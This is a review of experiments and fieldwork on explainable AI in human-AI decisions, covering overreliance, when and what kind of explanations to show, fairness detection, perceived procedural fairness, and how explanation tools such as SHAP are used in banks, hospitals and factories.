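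People who scored higher on a test of curiosity and exploration asked for help less often, perhaps because they were also more confident. People who asked for help were less confident in their decisions. Cau and Spano suggest that seeking help may undermine confidence, but people who are unsure are also more likely to seek help, which could explain the result instead.

### Judging before seeing the advice

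Requiring the loan officer to answer before she sees the AI's advice takes no extra work to build, and it gives her an opinion of her own to compare with the AI's. Earlier results were encouraging. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had made their own judgment first. In another experiment, judging first improved the performance of people and AI together.

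Their own experiment had the opposite result. They asked 298 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. An AI gave a suggestion for every student and was wrong about four. Half the participants saw the suggestion immediately, and the other half had to answer first and could change their answers after seeing it. Within each half, some participants also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's suggestion.

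Judging first increased overreliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 1.6. It did so with and without explanations, and explanations had no significant effect on reliance. They did affect reported trust in the AI. On a five-point scale, people who judged first reported more trust on average with explanations than without (3.34 versus 3.20), while those who saw the suggestion immediately reported less (3.09 versus 3.25).

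Spillner and colleagues think that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's view. People may also have taken the invitation to decide again as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Most reliance studies have people judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation, so their findings may not carry over to a bank where the recommendation is already on the screen when the officer opens the file.

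A third experiment by Kokje and colleagues showed advice only when the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. Its 86 participants judged 120 pairs of faces, a third of them without any advice. Participants did better with both ways of giving advice than when working alone. The table breaks down the errors as percentages of all decisions.

| Error | Advice always visible | Advice only on disagreement |
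|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | n/a | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The AI alone was wrong 7.5 percent of the time. People who saw its advice only when they disagreed with it did slightly better than the AI, but not significantly better than people who always saw the advice. They accepted wrong advice less often, yet agreed with the AI's mistakes more often overall, in 2.8 percent of cases compared with 2.1 percent. The problem is that a system that shows advice only on disagreement gives no warning when the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer. An explanation triggered by disagreement would have the same problem.

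### Explanations timed to a person's trust

A system can also decide when to explain by tracking how much the user trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had graduates answer school science questions and doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

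Doctors' trust in the AI at the start of a problem predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 26 percent of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to counteract both tendencies. If a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a short argument for its answer. If it was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of argument in advance. When trust was low, supporting arguments reduced the rejection of correct answers by 13 to 31 percent, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was high, counterarguments reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 to 23 percent. Participants made better decisions when both kinds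 were used in the same session than when only one was.

Other groups saw the same texts with every answer, regardless of their level of trust, and did not benefit in the same way. Doctors who always saw supporting arguments made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. This is unusually direct evidence that the same explanation can help or hurt depending on when it is shown.

The study's significance tests compared timed explanations with no explanations, but not with explanations shown every time. There were only 20 doctors and 30 graduates in each group. The explanations may also have changed how much people trusted the AI, so moments of low trust may not have been comparable across groups.

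Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test with the science questions, a 10-second pause without an explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low, which suggests that people who distrust an AI need reasons more than they need extra time.

A bank would also have to measure its officers' trust. The participants rated theirs after every problem, which officers would soon find tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but none of their methods was accurate enough to predict when it would be low or high.

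### Local against global explanations

The experiments so far mostly varied when people saw an explanation. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) studied scope by comparing local feature attributions with what they call model-centric explanations. They reanalysed two of their earlier experiments, one in which 146 people judged loan applications and one in which 96 people screened job applicants. The data on job applicants came from the experiment on four types of explanation on request. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence.

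When the AI was right, people with local explanations had 1.46 times the odds of deciding correctly. Cau and Spano's regression implies that this raised accuracy from about 49 to 59 percent when the AI's confidence was low, and from 73 to 81 percent when it was high. The AI's confidence therefore affected accuracy much more than the scope of the explanation did.

Higher accuracy on correct predictions could mean that local explanations are more persuasive, so Cau and Spano also looked at wrong predictions with low confidence. For these, local explanations made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the AI's mistake, but made people with a high need for cognition more likely to copy it. Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people may think harder about the explanation and convince themselves that the prediction is right.

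This finding comes from only 133 decisions, and the percentages in the article's text don't obviously match its regression. If the finding were reliable, a bank would have reason to give different explanations to different officers.

| Copied the AI's mistake | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition, as stated in the text | 28% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition, from the regression (hiring) | 81% | 62% |
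| High need for cognition, as stated in the text | 17% | 24% |
| High need for cognition, from the regression (hiring) | 67% | 80% |

Both sets of figures point in the same direction. The rates may have been much lower for loans than for hiring, but the article does not give the figures needed to check.

A more basic problem is that the loan experiment, which had most of the participants, compared two local methods, SHAP and Anchors, rather than local with global explanations. Its model-centric explanations were anchors, which usually leave most of a model's behaviour unexplained because each covers only the cases that meet its conditions. Only the hiring experiment included rules or descriptions for the whole model, and its original analysis found no significant difference between types of explanation.

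### Learning the model's logic in advance

The best evidence for describing a model up front comes from two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn and colleagues, 2025). They tested whether seeing a model's general logic helps professionals recognise the limits of their own judgement. For example, a loan officer might learn that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, a factor she has always ignored. She might then doubt her own judgement of new clients and leave those cases to the AI.

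In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of four flats. Everyone first saw three example flats with the AI's predictions. About half also saw local explanations for these examples and graphs showing how a flat's size, age and other features affected the AI's predictions in general. For each of the four flats, the agents then decided whether to predict the price themselves or delegate the prediction to the AI. They did not know what the AI would predict, and they got no explanation for these flats.

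| Average result | No description | Up-front description |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' confidence in their own predictions | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Own predictions within 10 percent of the price | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Flats delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Final error | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The description made the agents less overconfident but not significantly better at predicting prices. Most of the improvement came from a better division of the work. On the predictions they kept for themselves, agents with the description had a 39 percent smaller error than agents without it, which suggests that they had learned to hand over the flats they would have misjudged. When agents had to choose whether to hand over a flat before seeing anything about it, the description did not make the predictions they kept more accurate. This supports von Zahn and colleagues' view that the agents had not simply become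 better at pricing.

Even so, the agents should have delegated everything, because the AI alone had an average error of €113,524, well below either group's. When an AI is this much better than the person using it, almost anything that increases delegation will improve the results.

The second experiment is a better test, because the gap between people and the AI was smaller. Finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. As in the first experiment, they first saw either a description of the AI's general logic or no explanation. Von Zahn and colleagues analysed results from 152 of them. The description raised delegation to the AI from 53.5 to 59.1 percent and accuracy from 63.2 to 66 percent.

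Extra delegation alone would not have produced that gain. In a preliminary test, people working alone were right about 57 percent of the time, and the AI was right on fewer than 70 percent of the loans. Handing over another 5.6 percent of the loans at random would have raised accuracy by less than one point, but accuracy actually rose by 2.8 points. The workers' confidence fell further for loans that people usually got wrong (from 67.5 to 61 percent) than for those they usually got right (from 69.8 to 66.2 percent). They still lost some justified confidence, which could lead skilled officers to hand over cases they would have judged well.

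The effect appeared mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. This makes sense, since a description that confirms what the officer already believes gives her no reason to doubt herself. However, von Zahn and colleagues grouped people by the answers they gave after seeing the description, rather than assigning them to agree or disagree with the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

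These results are more encouraging than most of those for local explanations, but the task was different. Participants chose who should decide and never had to judge a particular piece of advice. The experiments compared having a description with having none, so they don't show that a global explanation works better than a local one. The task could not have included a local explanation of the AI's output, because that would have revealed the prediction.

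### Telling people where a model fails

An officer can't learn how often a model is wrong from its general logic, but might from a model card that breaks down accuracy by group. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this kind of information, which they call behavior descriptions, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds.

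Each person judged 30 cases. Some worked alone, some saw answers from a simulated AI that they believed was 90 percent accurate, and some saw both the answers and warnings. The AI was right in 19 of 20 ordinary cases. The other ten cases came from two groups of five, such as very short reviews and reviews with many exclamation marks. The AI was right in two cases in the first group and one in the second. When a case from either group came up, people who received warnings saw the AI's accuracy for that type of case.

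On the reviews and the birds, people who got warnings did significantly better than people working alone, but people who got the AI's answers without warnings did not. On the satellite images, where people alone were already about 90 percent accurate, neither form of help made a significant difference overall.

Cabrera and colleagues present this as evidence that the descriptions work, but the more relevant comparison is between advice with and without warnings, and there the overall difference was not significant in any task. The warnings helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers trusted them and did worse than people working alone, and the warnings brought accuracy back up.

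The review task shows that warnings can be hard to use. Each review has only two possible answers, so if an AI is right on about one in five reviews of some type, the opposite answer is right on about four in five. A participant who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on both weak groups would have got 26 of the 30 right, compared with 22 for someone who always followed it. Yet the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues think the participants didn't know what to do with the information. A bank would probably need to add an instruction to the warning, such as to send these cases to a second officer.

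The warnings also had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or wanted to use it again. This is reassuring for developers who fear that admitting a model's faults will put people off, but with about 25 people per group, only a large difference could be detected.

These descriptions were global in content, since they covered whole types of cases, but they appeared beside the individual cases they applied to. An officer who reads the same facts in a model card has to remember them and recognise when they apply. Cabrera and colleagues mention showing descriptions during training as an alternative, but did not test it.

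### Missing comparisons

None of these experiments compared an up-front description of a model with local explanations on request. Von Zahn and colleagues gave their control groups no explanation. Cau and Spano compared explanations of different scope, but did not vary the timing within either task. Kokje and colleagues compared showing information on request with showing it automatically, but the information was a verdict or a single score. None of the experiments made that comparison with a full feature attribution, or compared a warning about a model's weak spots before the first case with the same warning beside each affected case.

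A direct test could divide loan officers into four groups. Two would get local explanations and two a global description, and in each pair one group would see the explanation in advance and the other only on request. The group given local explanations in advance would study sample decisions, since nobody can explain a decision the model has not yet made. A fifth group would get advice alone, to show whether any of the explanations helped. All groups would need to see enough wrong recommendations to reveal overreliance, which was a problem in the face-matching experiments.

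The test would also have to last longer than a single session. The estate agents took about 12 minutes and the finance workers about 47, so neither experiment shows whether an officer still remembers a briefing after a month of cases. The effect of a button may change over time, as the officer learns which recommendations are worth questioning or stops clicking it.

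## Experiments on fairness: detecting bias, feeling fairly treated, and deciding fairly

An explanation of a bank's lending model might help a loan officer notice that the model is unfair, make a refused applicant feel more fairly treated, or help the officer make fairer decisions. Researchers measure these three outcomes in different ways, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse. For example, a reassuring explanation of a biased model may make applicants feel better treated but make officers less likely to notice the bias.

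The literature often does not distinguish between these outcomes. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, sorted the claims in 175 articles into seven types. They found many claims vague about which kind of fairness an explanation would improve, and for whom.

| Claim about explanations | A main objection |
|---|---|
| They make AI fair | Fairness has several meanings, and some of them conflict |
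| They let people check whether a model is fair | A low weight on race or gender does not establish that groups have equal outcomes |
| They reveal where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on the definition of fairness built into the method |
| They help developers make a model fairer | Removing patterns specific to a group can make the model worse for that group |
| They help people judge fairness | The organisation being judged chooses what to reveal |
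| They make people feel that a system is fair | An accurate account of a biased system can do the opposite |
| They help people act on their own idea of fairness | A misleading explanation can lead them to reject good advice or accept bad advice |

### Two definitions of a fair outcome

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants in every group. Equal opportunity requires this only among applicants who would repay. Suppose the hypothetical lender, which approves everyone without high debt, receives 100 applications from each of three groups.

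| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 32 | 24 |
| Share of repayers approved | 80% | 80% | 60% |

Of the two definitions, groups A and B meet only equal opportunity, and groups B and C meet only demographic parity. The definitions can also be hard to satisfy together. To meet both for A and B without changing its decisions about A, the lender would have to approve another 12 people from B, all of whom would default.

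No single applicant's explanation shows any of this. Every applicant the lender refuses, in all three groups, gets the same accurate reason (high debt) and the same counterfactual (approval with low debt). Finding the differences requires counting decisions by group. Equal opportunity is especially hard to check in lending because a real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

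A single explanation can reveal a different kind of unfairness, in which a model treats two people differently although they differ only in race or gender. A refused applicant whose counterfactual is "approved if you were a man" has good evidence of it. Deck and colleagues reject some researchers' claim that a low attribution for race or gender proves that a model gives groups equal outcomes. Other inputs can carry the same information, as debt does here. Also, if groups differ in how often they would repay, a model may need to use group membership to achieve demographic parity.

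Using such information can also be fairer than ignoring it. Deck and colleagues give the example of admissions tests, where students with money can pay for training and retake the exam. The same score may then predict different results at college for different groups, and a model that doesn't include group membership can't adjust for the difference.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that a model can pass every standard test of its outcomes and still reach those outcomes through unfair reasoning. An auditor checking for both kinds of unfairness has to examine the model's reasoning as well as its outcomes.

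People sometimes think it fairer for a model to be more accurate for one group than for another. For *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88 percent of the time, and one trained only on Race B was right 78 percent of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three combined models, which were right 88 percent of the time for both races, 83 percent for both, or 88 percent for Race A and 78 percent for Race B. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for the combined model to keep the difference. The researchers recruited through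 a university's engineering and computer science department, student residences and data science groups, so other people may disagree.

### Detecting an unfair model

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested which explanations draw people's attention to unfairness. They trained a small model, with race among its inputs, on the Florida data behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest. They trained a second version on data adjusted to reduce the bias against African American defendants. Each of 160 online workers saw one model's predictions with one of four kinds of explanation.

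| Explanation | Scope | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Global | Plus and minus signs for how much each feature counts |
| Training data | Global | For each category, such as an age band, the share of past defendants with the predicted outcome |
| Counterfactual | Local | Which changes to this defendant would switch the prediction |
| Similar cases | Local | The share of matching past defendants with the predicted outcome |

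Each participant judged six defendants and rated how fairly the software had made each prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the six came from a set of cases in which the unadjusted model would have changed its prediction if the defendant had been of the other race.

People rated these two predictions as less fair than the other four, and they rated the adjusted model as fairer than the original. The gap between the two kinds of case was larger with local explanations. This makes sense because a counterfactual can show directly that a different race would have changed the result, while someone reading the feature weights has to work out that the defendant is close enough to the decision boundary for race to matter. However, the statistical support is modest. Counterfactuals and feature weights were the only pair of local and global explanations that clearly differed to a statistically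 significant degree.

A counterfactual that mentioned race lowered the ratings only among people who already objected to using race, and not among the third or so of participants who thought that using it was fair or were neutral. Global explanations further raised the ratings given by people who already trusted machine learning. A bank that publishes a description of its model may therefore reassure the readers who were least likely to question it.

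Every group in the experiment saw explanations, so it cannot show whether any of the four was better than none. It also measured how fair people thought the predictions were, which is only an indirect sign of whether they had found the fault.

#### Accurate detail that hides the problem

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a much cruder model. It predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. On records of 20,000 real candidates, it was right 93.7 percent of the time. Most candidates pass, so a model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been more accurate, at 94.8 percent.

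The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. They fell into three groups of nearly equal size.

- One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it.
- Another group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The remaining group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate's grades and other features with everyone else's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

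The added information was accurate, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to see that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other groups. They followed it in 89.3 percent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 75.3 percent, and trusted it more than the people who saw the least. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Both groups with extra information rated the model fairer towards different races, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 in the group with the least. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and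 ethics did not differ significantly.

Only three participants came close to naming the information that drove the predictions, and none got it entirely right, even though the model's whole rule can be stated in one sentence. A counterfactual such as "this candidate would pass if he were white" would have revealed the rule, as would a table of predicted pass rates by race and gender. Participants saw neither, so the experiment is evidence about irrelevant detail, not about explanations in general.

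A well-meaning designer may add every available chart to a screen in order to be open, but the charts can make a discriminatory model look carefully built. Several studies reviewed by Deck and colleagues show that organisations can also deliberately design explanations to hide a model's bias.

### Feeling fairly treated

People tend to see a machine's decision as less fair than the same kind of decision by a person. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found this in two experiments about AI judges, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. The gap narrowed when the people in the case got a hearing before the AI judge, and when its decisions were easier to interpret.

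Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with an AI's help, according to the UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Some read a global explanation, which described how the AI worked. Others read a local explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the global explanation and 4.33 with the local one, so the explanation's scope made little difference.

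The researchers attribute 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust to respect. People apparently took an explanation as a sign that the court cared whether they understood, and a court can give that impression even when its ruling is wrong.

#### When fewer appeals are a good thing

The release presents the lower intention to appeal as a sign of legitimacy. Whether it is a benefit depends on which appeals people drop. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, 20 of them wrong, and an appeal always corrects a wrong ruling. The table compares two imaginary explanations that reduce appeals by the same amount.

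| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | 40 | 24 | 15 |
| All appeals | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong rulings that stand | 10 | 14 | 5 |

The informative explanation helps people recognise whether they have a case. People with a hopeless case save money and months of worry, and more people with a good case appeal. The reassuring explanation makes everyone less likely to appeal, so four more people live with a wrong ruling. Fewer appeals also make it harder for the court to discover that its AI keeps making the same mistake.

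The Dublin figures fit either interpretation, because they do not separate mistaken rulings from correct ones. To distinguish between the interpretations, researchers would have to give some participants a mistaken ruling and check whether the explanation makes them more likely to object.

Letting people contest decisions can help correct errors. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* describes theories in which it also respects a person's dignity, as someone who can reason about her own case or as a member of a community. According to these theories, an appeal can be valuable to the person who brings it even if it fails. An explanation that leaves her satisfied may also respect her dignity, but one that merely persuades her to give up does not.

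These rulings were imagined, and people who actually lose a home or custody of a child may care less about how politely the court treated them. There is little evidence from real cases for comparison. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the British justice system affected the individuals whose cases went through them.

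### Deciding fairly

A person who overrules a biased AI in the right cases could make decisions fairer. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people do this. Their 600 participants read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, a simplified version of how recruiters search for candidates. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It got six wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

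A third of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw the words that LIME had identified as influential. Half of this group saw words from a model that used only job-relevant words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other half saw words from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband", "she" and "dance". The two models gave identical recommendations for all 14 biographies.

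Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 59 percent without explanations, 57 percent with job-related words and 58 percent with gendered words. But the groups differed in how their errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41 percent of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22 percent of the men. Gendered words halved that gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, and job-related words widened it. The gap in the opposite error, mistaking teachers for professors, also shrank with gendered words and grew with job-related ones.

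The gendered words made people suspicious. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that participants who saw these words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than those who saw job-related words, but no better at choosing which recommendations to override. They classified more women as professors, including women who were actually teachers.

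The gap is an imperfect measure of good judgement. The AI was wrong about three of the four women professors and none of the three men professors, so anyone who always followed it would have had a gap of 75 points. Someone who tossed a coin would have had no gap on average. Overriding more recommendations at random therefore makes people's errors more equal without making them any better at the task. Equalising errors can still be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that people recognised the AI's mistakes.

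The job-related words misleadingly reassured participants, who rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when they saw those words and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones, although its recommendations and mistakes were the same. Participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52 percent of its recommendations, compared with 31 percent for those who thought it fairest. As fairness ratings fell among participants who saw gendered words, good and bad overrides rose at about the same rate. In a bank, a model that has learned to disadvantage women through inputs that seem legitimate could likewise avoid the scrutiny that an openly gendered input would attract.

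#### Warning people about bias

With attributions, people have to infer bias from the inputs. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that told people about bias directly. The 48 participants decided whether to grant parole to imaginary candidates, whose criminal records came from the COMPAS data. The researchers gave the same records to men and women and to Black and white candidates, so neither sex nor race was related to reoffending among these candidates.

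Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, against which ethnic group, and how much each feature contributed. No real model was used. The recommendations were right half the time by design, and the charts displayed random numbers, half indicating high bias and half low. The experiment therefore tests the effect of receiving a bias warning, not the value of an accurate one.

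For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference between groups on several measures, such as the share of candidates denied parole. They report that most of these gaps, for sex as well as race, were significantly smaller when people saw the charts than when they decided alone. The improvement over unexplained recommendations was only marginal.

A simpler explanation for much of the improvement is that chance produces smaller gaps when people make more decisions. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The 8 decisions made alone covered only four candidates of each race, so even an unbiased person would often deny parole to, say, three of one race and two of the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so these chance differences did not cancel out across participants. The table compares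 their results with the gaps expected if people decided by tossing a coin.

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap in parole denials by race | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Expected gap from coin tosses | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

Decisions made by coin toss would show almost the whole decline in this measure, so the decline is little evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not significantly affect the results. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would settle whether the charts made people fairer.

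The charts also seemed to improve people's decisions to deny parole. On average, 63 percent of the candidates they turned down with a chart had gone on to reoffend, compared with 45 percent when they decided alone. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. The 45 percent figure is suspicious because half of the candidates had reoffended, so denying parole at random would give about 50 percent. It may come from averaging percentages across people who each denied parole only a few times.

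Participants understood the charts reasonably well, correctly identifying the amount of bias 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time. But they found the system harder to use with charts than without any AI, rating it 65 out of 100 compared with 76.

Even if such warnings change decisions, a bank would need to make sure they are true. An officer who reads that the model is biased against women may approve women it advised her to refuse. If the model does underrate women, some of those approvals correct its errors, but if the warning is false, she lends to women who can't repay.

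## How explanations and model descriptions are used in practice

In experiments, researchers show participants an explanation, but at work somebody first has to build or buy the explanation tool, and then people have to open it, read it correctly and find time to act on it. Surveys, interviews and fieldwork show how often that happens, but rarely whether decisions improve as a result.

### Who uses explanations

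For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. About 20 of them were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The main users were engineers, who checked models before release, mostly with feature attributions such as Shapley values. Some loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators also received attributions, but the people affected by decisions seldom did.

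Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to outsiders. The explanations often conflicted with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a correlation with no causal basis. Some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked leaking private information. One research scientist recalled that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, though in some organisations it became a formality.

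None of the interviewees had deployed a global explanation, by which Bhatt and colleagues meant techniques such as surrogate models rather than documents such as model cards. This has probably changed, at least in finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey answered by 118 firms, 81 percent of those using AI used some explanation method. The most common were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs (72 percent), and Shapley values (64 percent). Only 34 percent of firms using or planning to use AI said they understood it completely, while 46 percent said they understood it partially, largely because they had bought models from other companies. The survey does not distinguish between a bank that ran SHAP once during development and one whose loan officers see the results every day.

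Explanations may now be reaching more people outside engineering teams. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, reports that practitioners increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to show particular audiences the features and outputs that matter to them.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Their goals included understanding patterns in data (20 people), increasing trust (20) and debugging a model (18), but only three mentioned complying with regulations. They chose methods mostly because these were easy to implement (18) or popular (16), and only ten cited rigorous research. Eight either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, a problem that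 also stood out in interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025).

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real work, but 26 of their 34 respondents said explanations had helped moderately or significantly. Neither view is well supported. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and it is hard to judge whether an explanation helped without being able to check it.

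### How data scientists misread explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which is designed to be readable, and five used SHAP charts of an opaque model. The researchers had built common problems into the exercise.

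| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Explanations of 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| An average age, 38, stood in for some people's real ages | 4 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
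| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants did best on the two problems that the researchers' questions nearly revealed, and worse on those they had to spot in a chart. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The age problem shows how an accurate explanation of a model can mislead people who treat it as evidence about the world. The researchers had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at 38, and the charts correctly showed this. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Another ran a separate statistical test on the same faulty data and took its agreement with SHAP as confirmation.

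Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who were randomly assigned to see GAM or SHAP charts. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. The altered charts lowered people's confidence in the model, but not their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for use. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

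People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and had less confidence in the model when the GAM charts were false. This somewhat supports Rudin's preference for readable models, although the two tools also drew their charts differently. The participants worked with someone else's data and had nothing at stake, so a team that knew its own data might have caught more errors.

### Radiologists with tools that give no reasons

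*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is based on ten months of observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI to help diagnose lung and breast cancer and assess children's bone age. None of the tools explained its results. Radiologists made their own judgment before looking at the AI's, and the two often differed, which left the radiologists less certain.

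Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnoses. Their tool circled possible nodules (small spots that may be cancerous) on CT scans. When a circle surprised them, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One doctor examined three unexpected circles this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. In the other two departments, radiologists mostly ignored the AI or accepted its results without much thought.

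Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to these checking habits, which took extra time from already overworked doctors. The scans probably mattered too, since a CT scan offers many more ways to examine a suspicious spot than a single X-ray. A circle gives no reason for the AI's judgment, but it shows the radiologist where to look, and the lung radiologists could work out the rest from the scan. This suggests that a professional can do without an explanation if the AI's output is specific enough to check.

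This kind of fieldwork can reveal habits that a short experiment would miss, but it does not show whether the lung radiologists' revised diagnoses were more accurate.

### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately professionals did tasks close to their normal work. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In an online experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

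| Average result | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

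Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty images a person catches and the share of sound images they pass. The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so their improvement came only from fewer false alarms. Judging from the figures, they correctly cleared about 77 percent of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68 percent without. Neither workers nor radiologists took longer with heatmaps.

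If the groups were equal in size, these gains come to about 1.0 standard deviation for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. Haag's meta-analysis found an average gain of only 0.09 from adding explanations to AI advice. Several features of these experiments could explain the difference.

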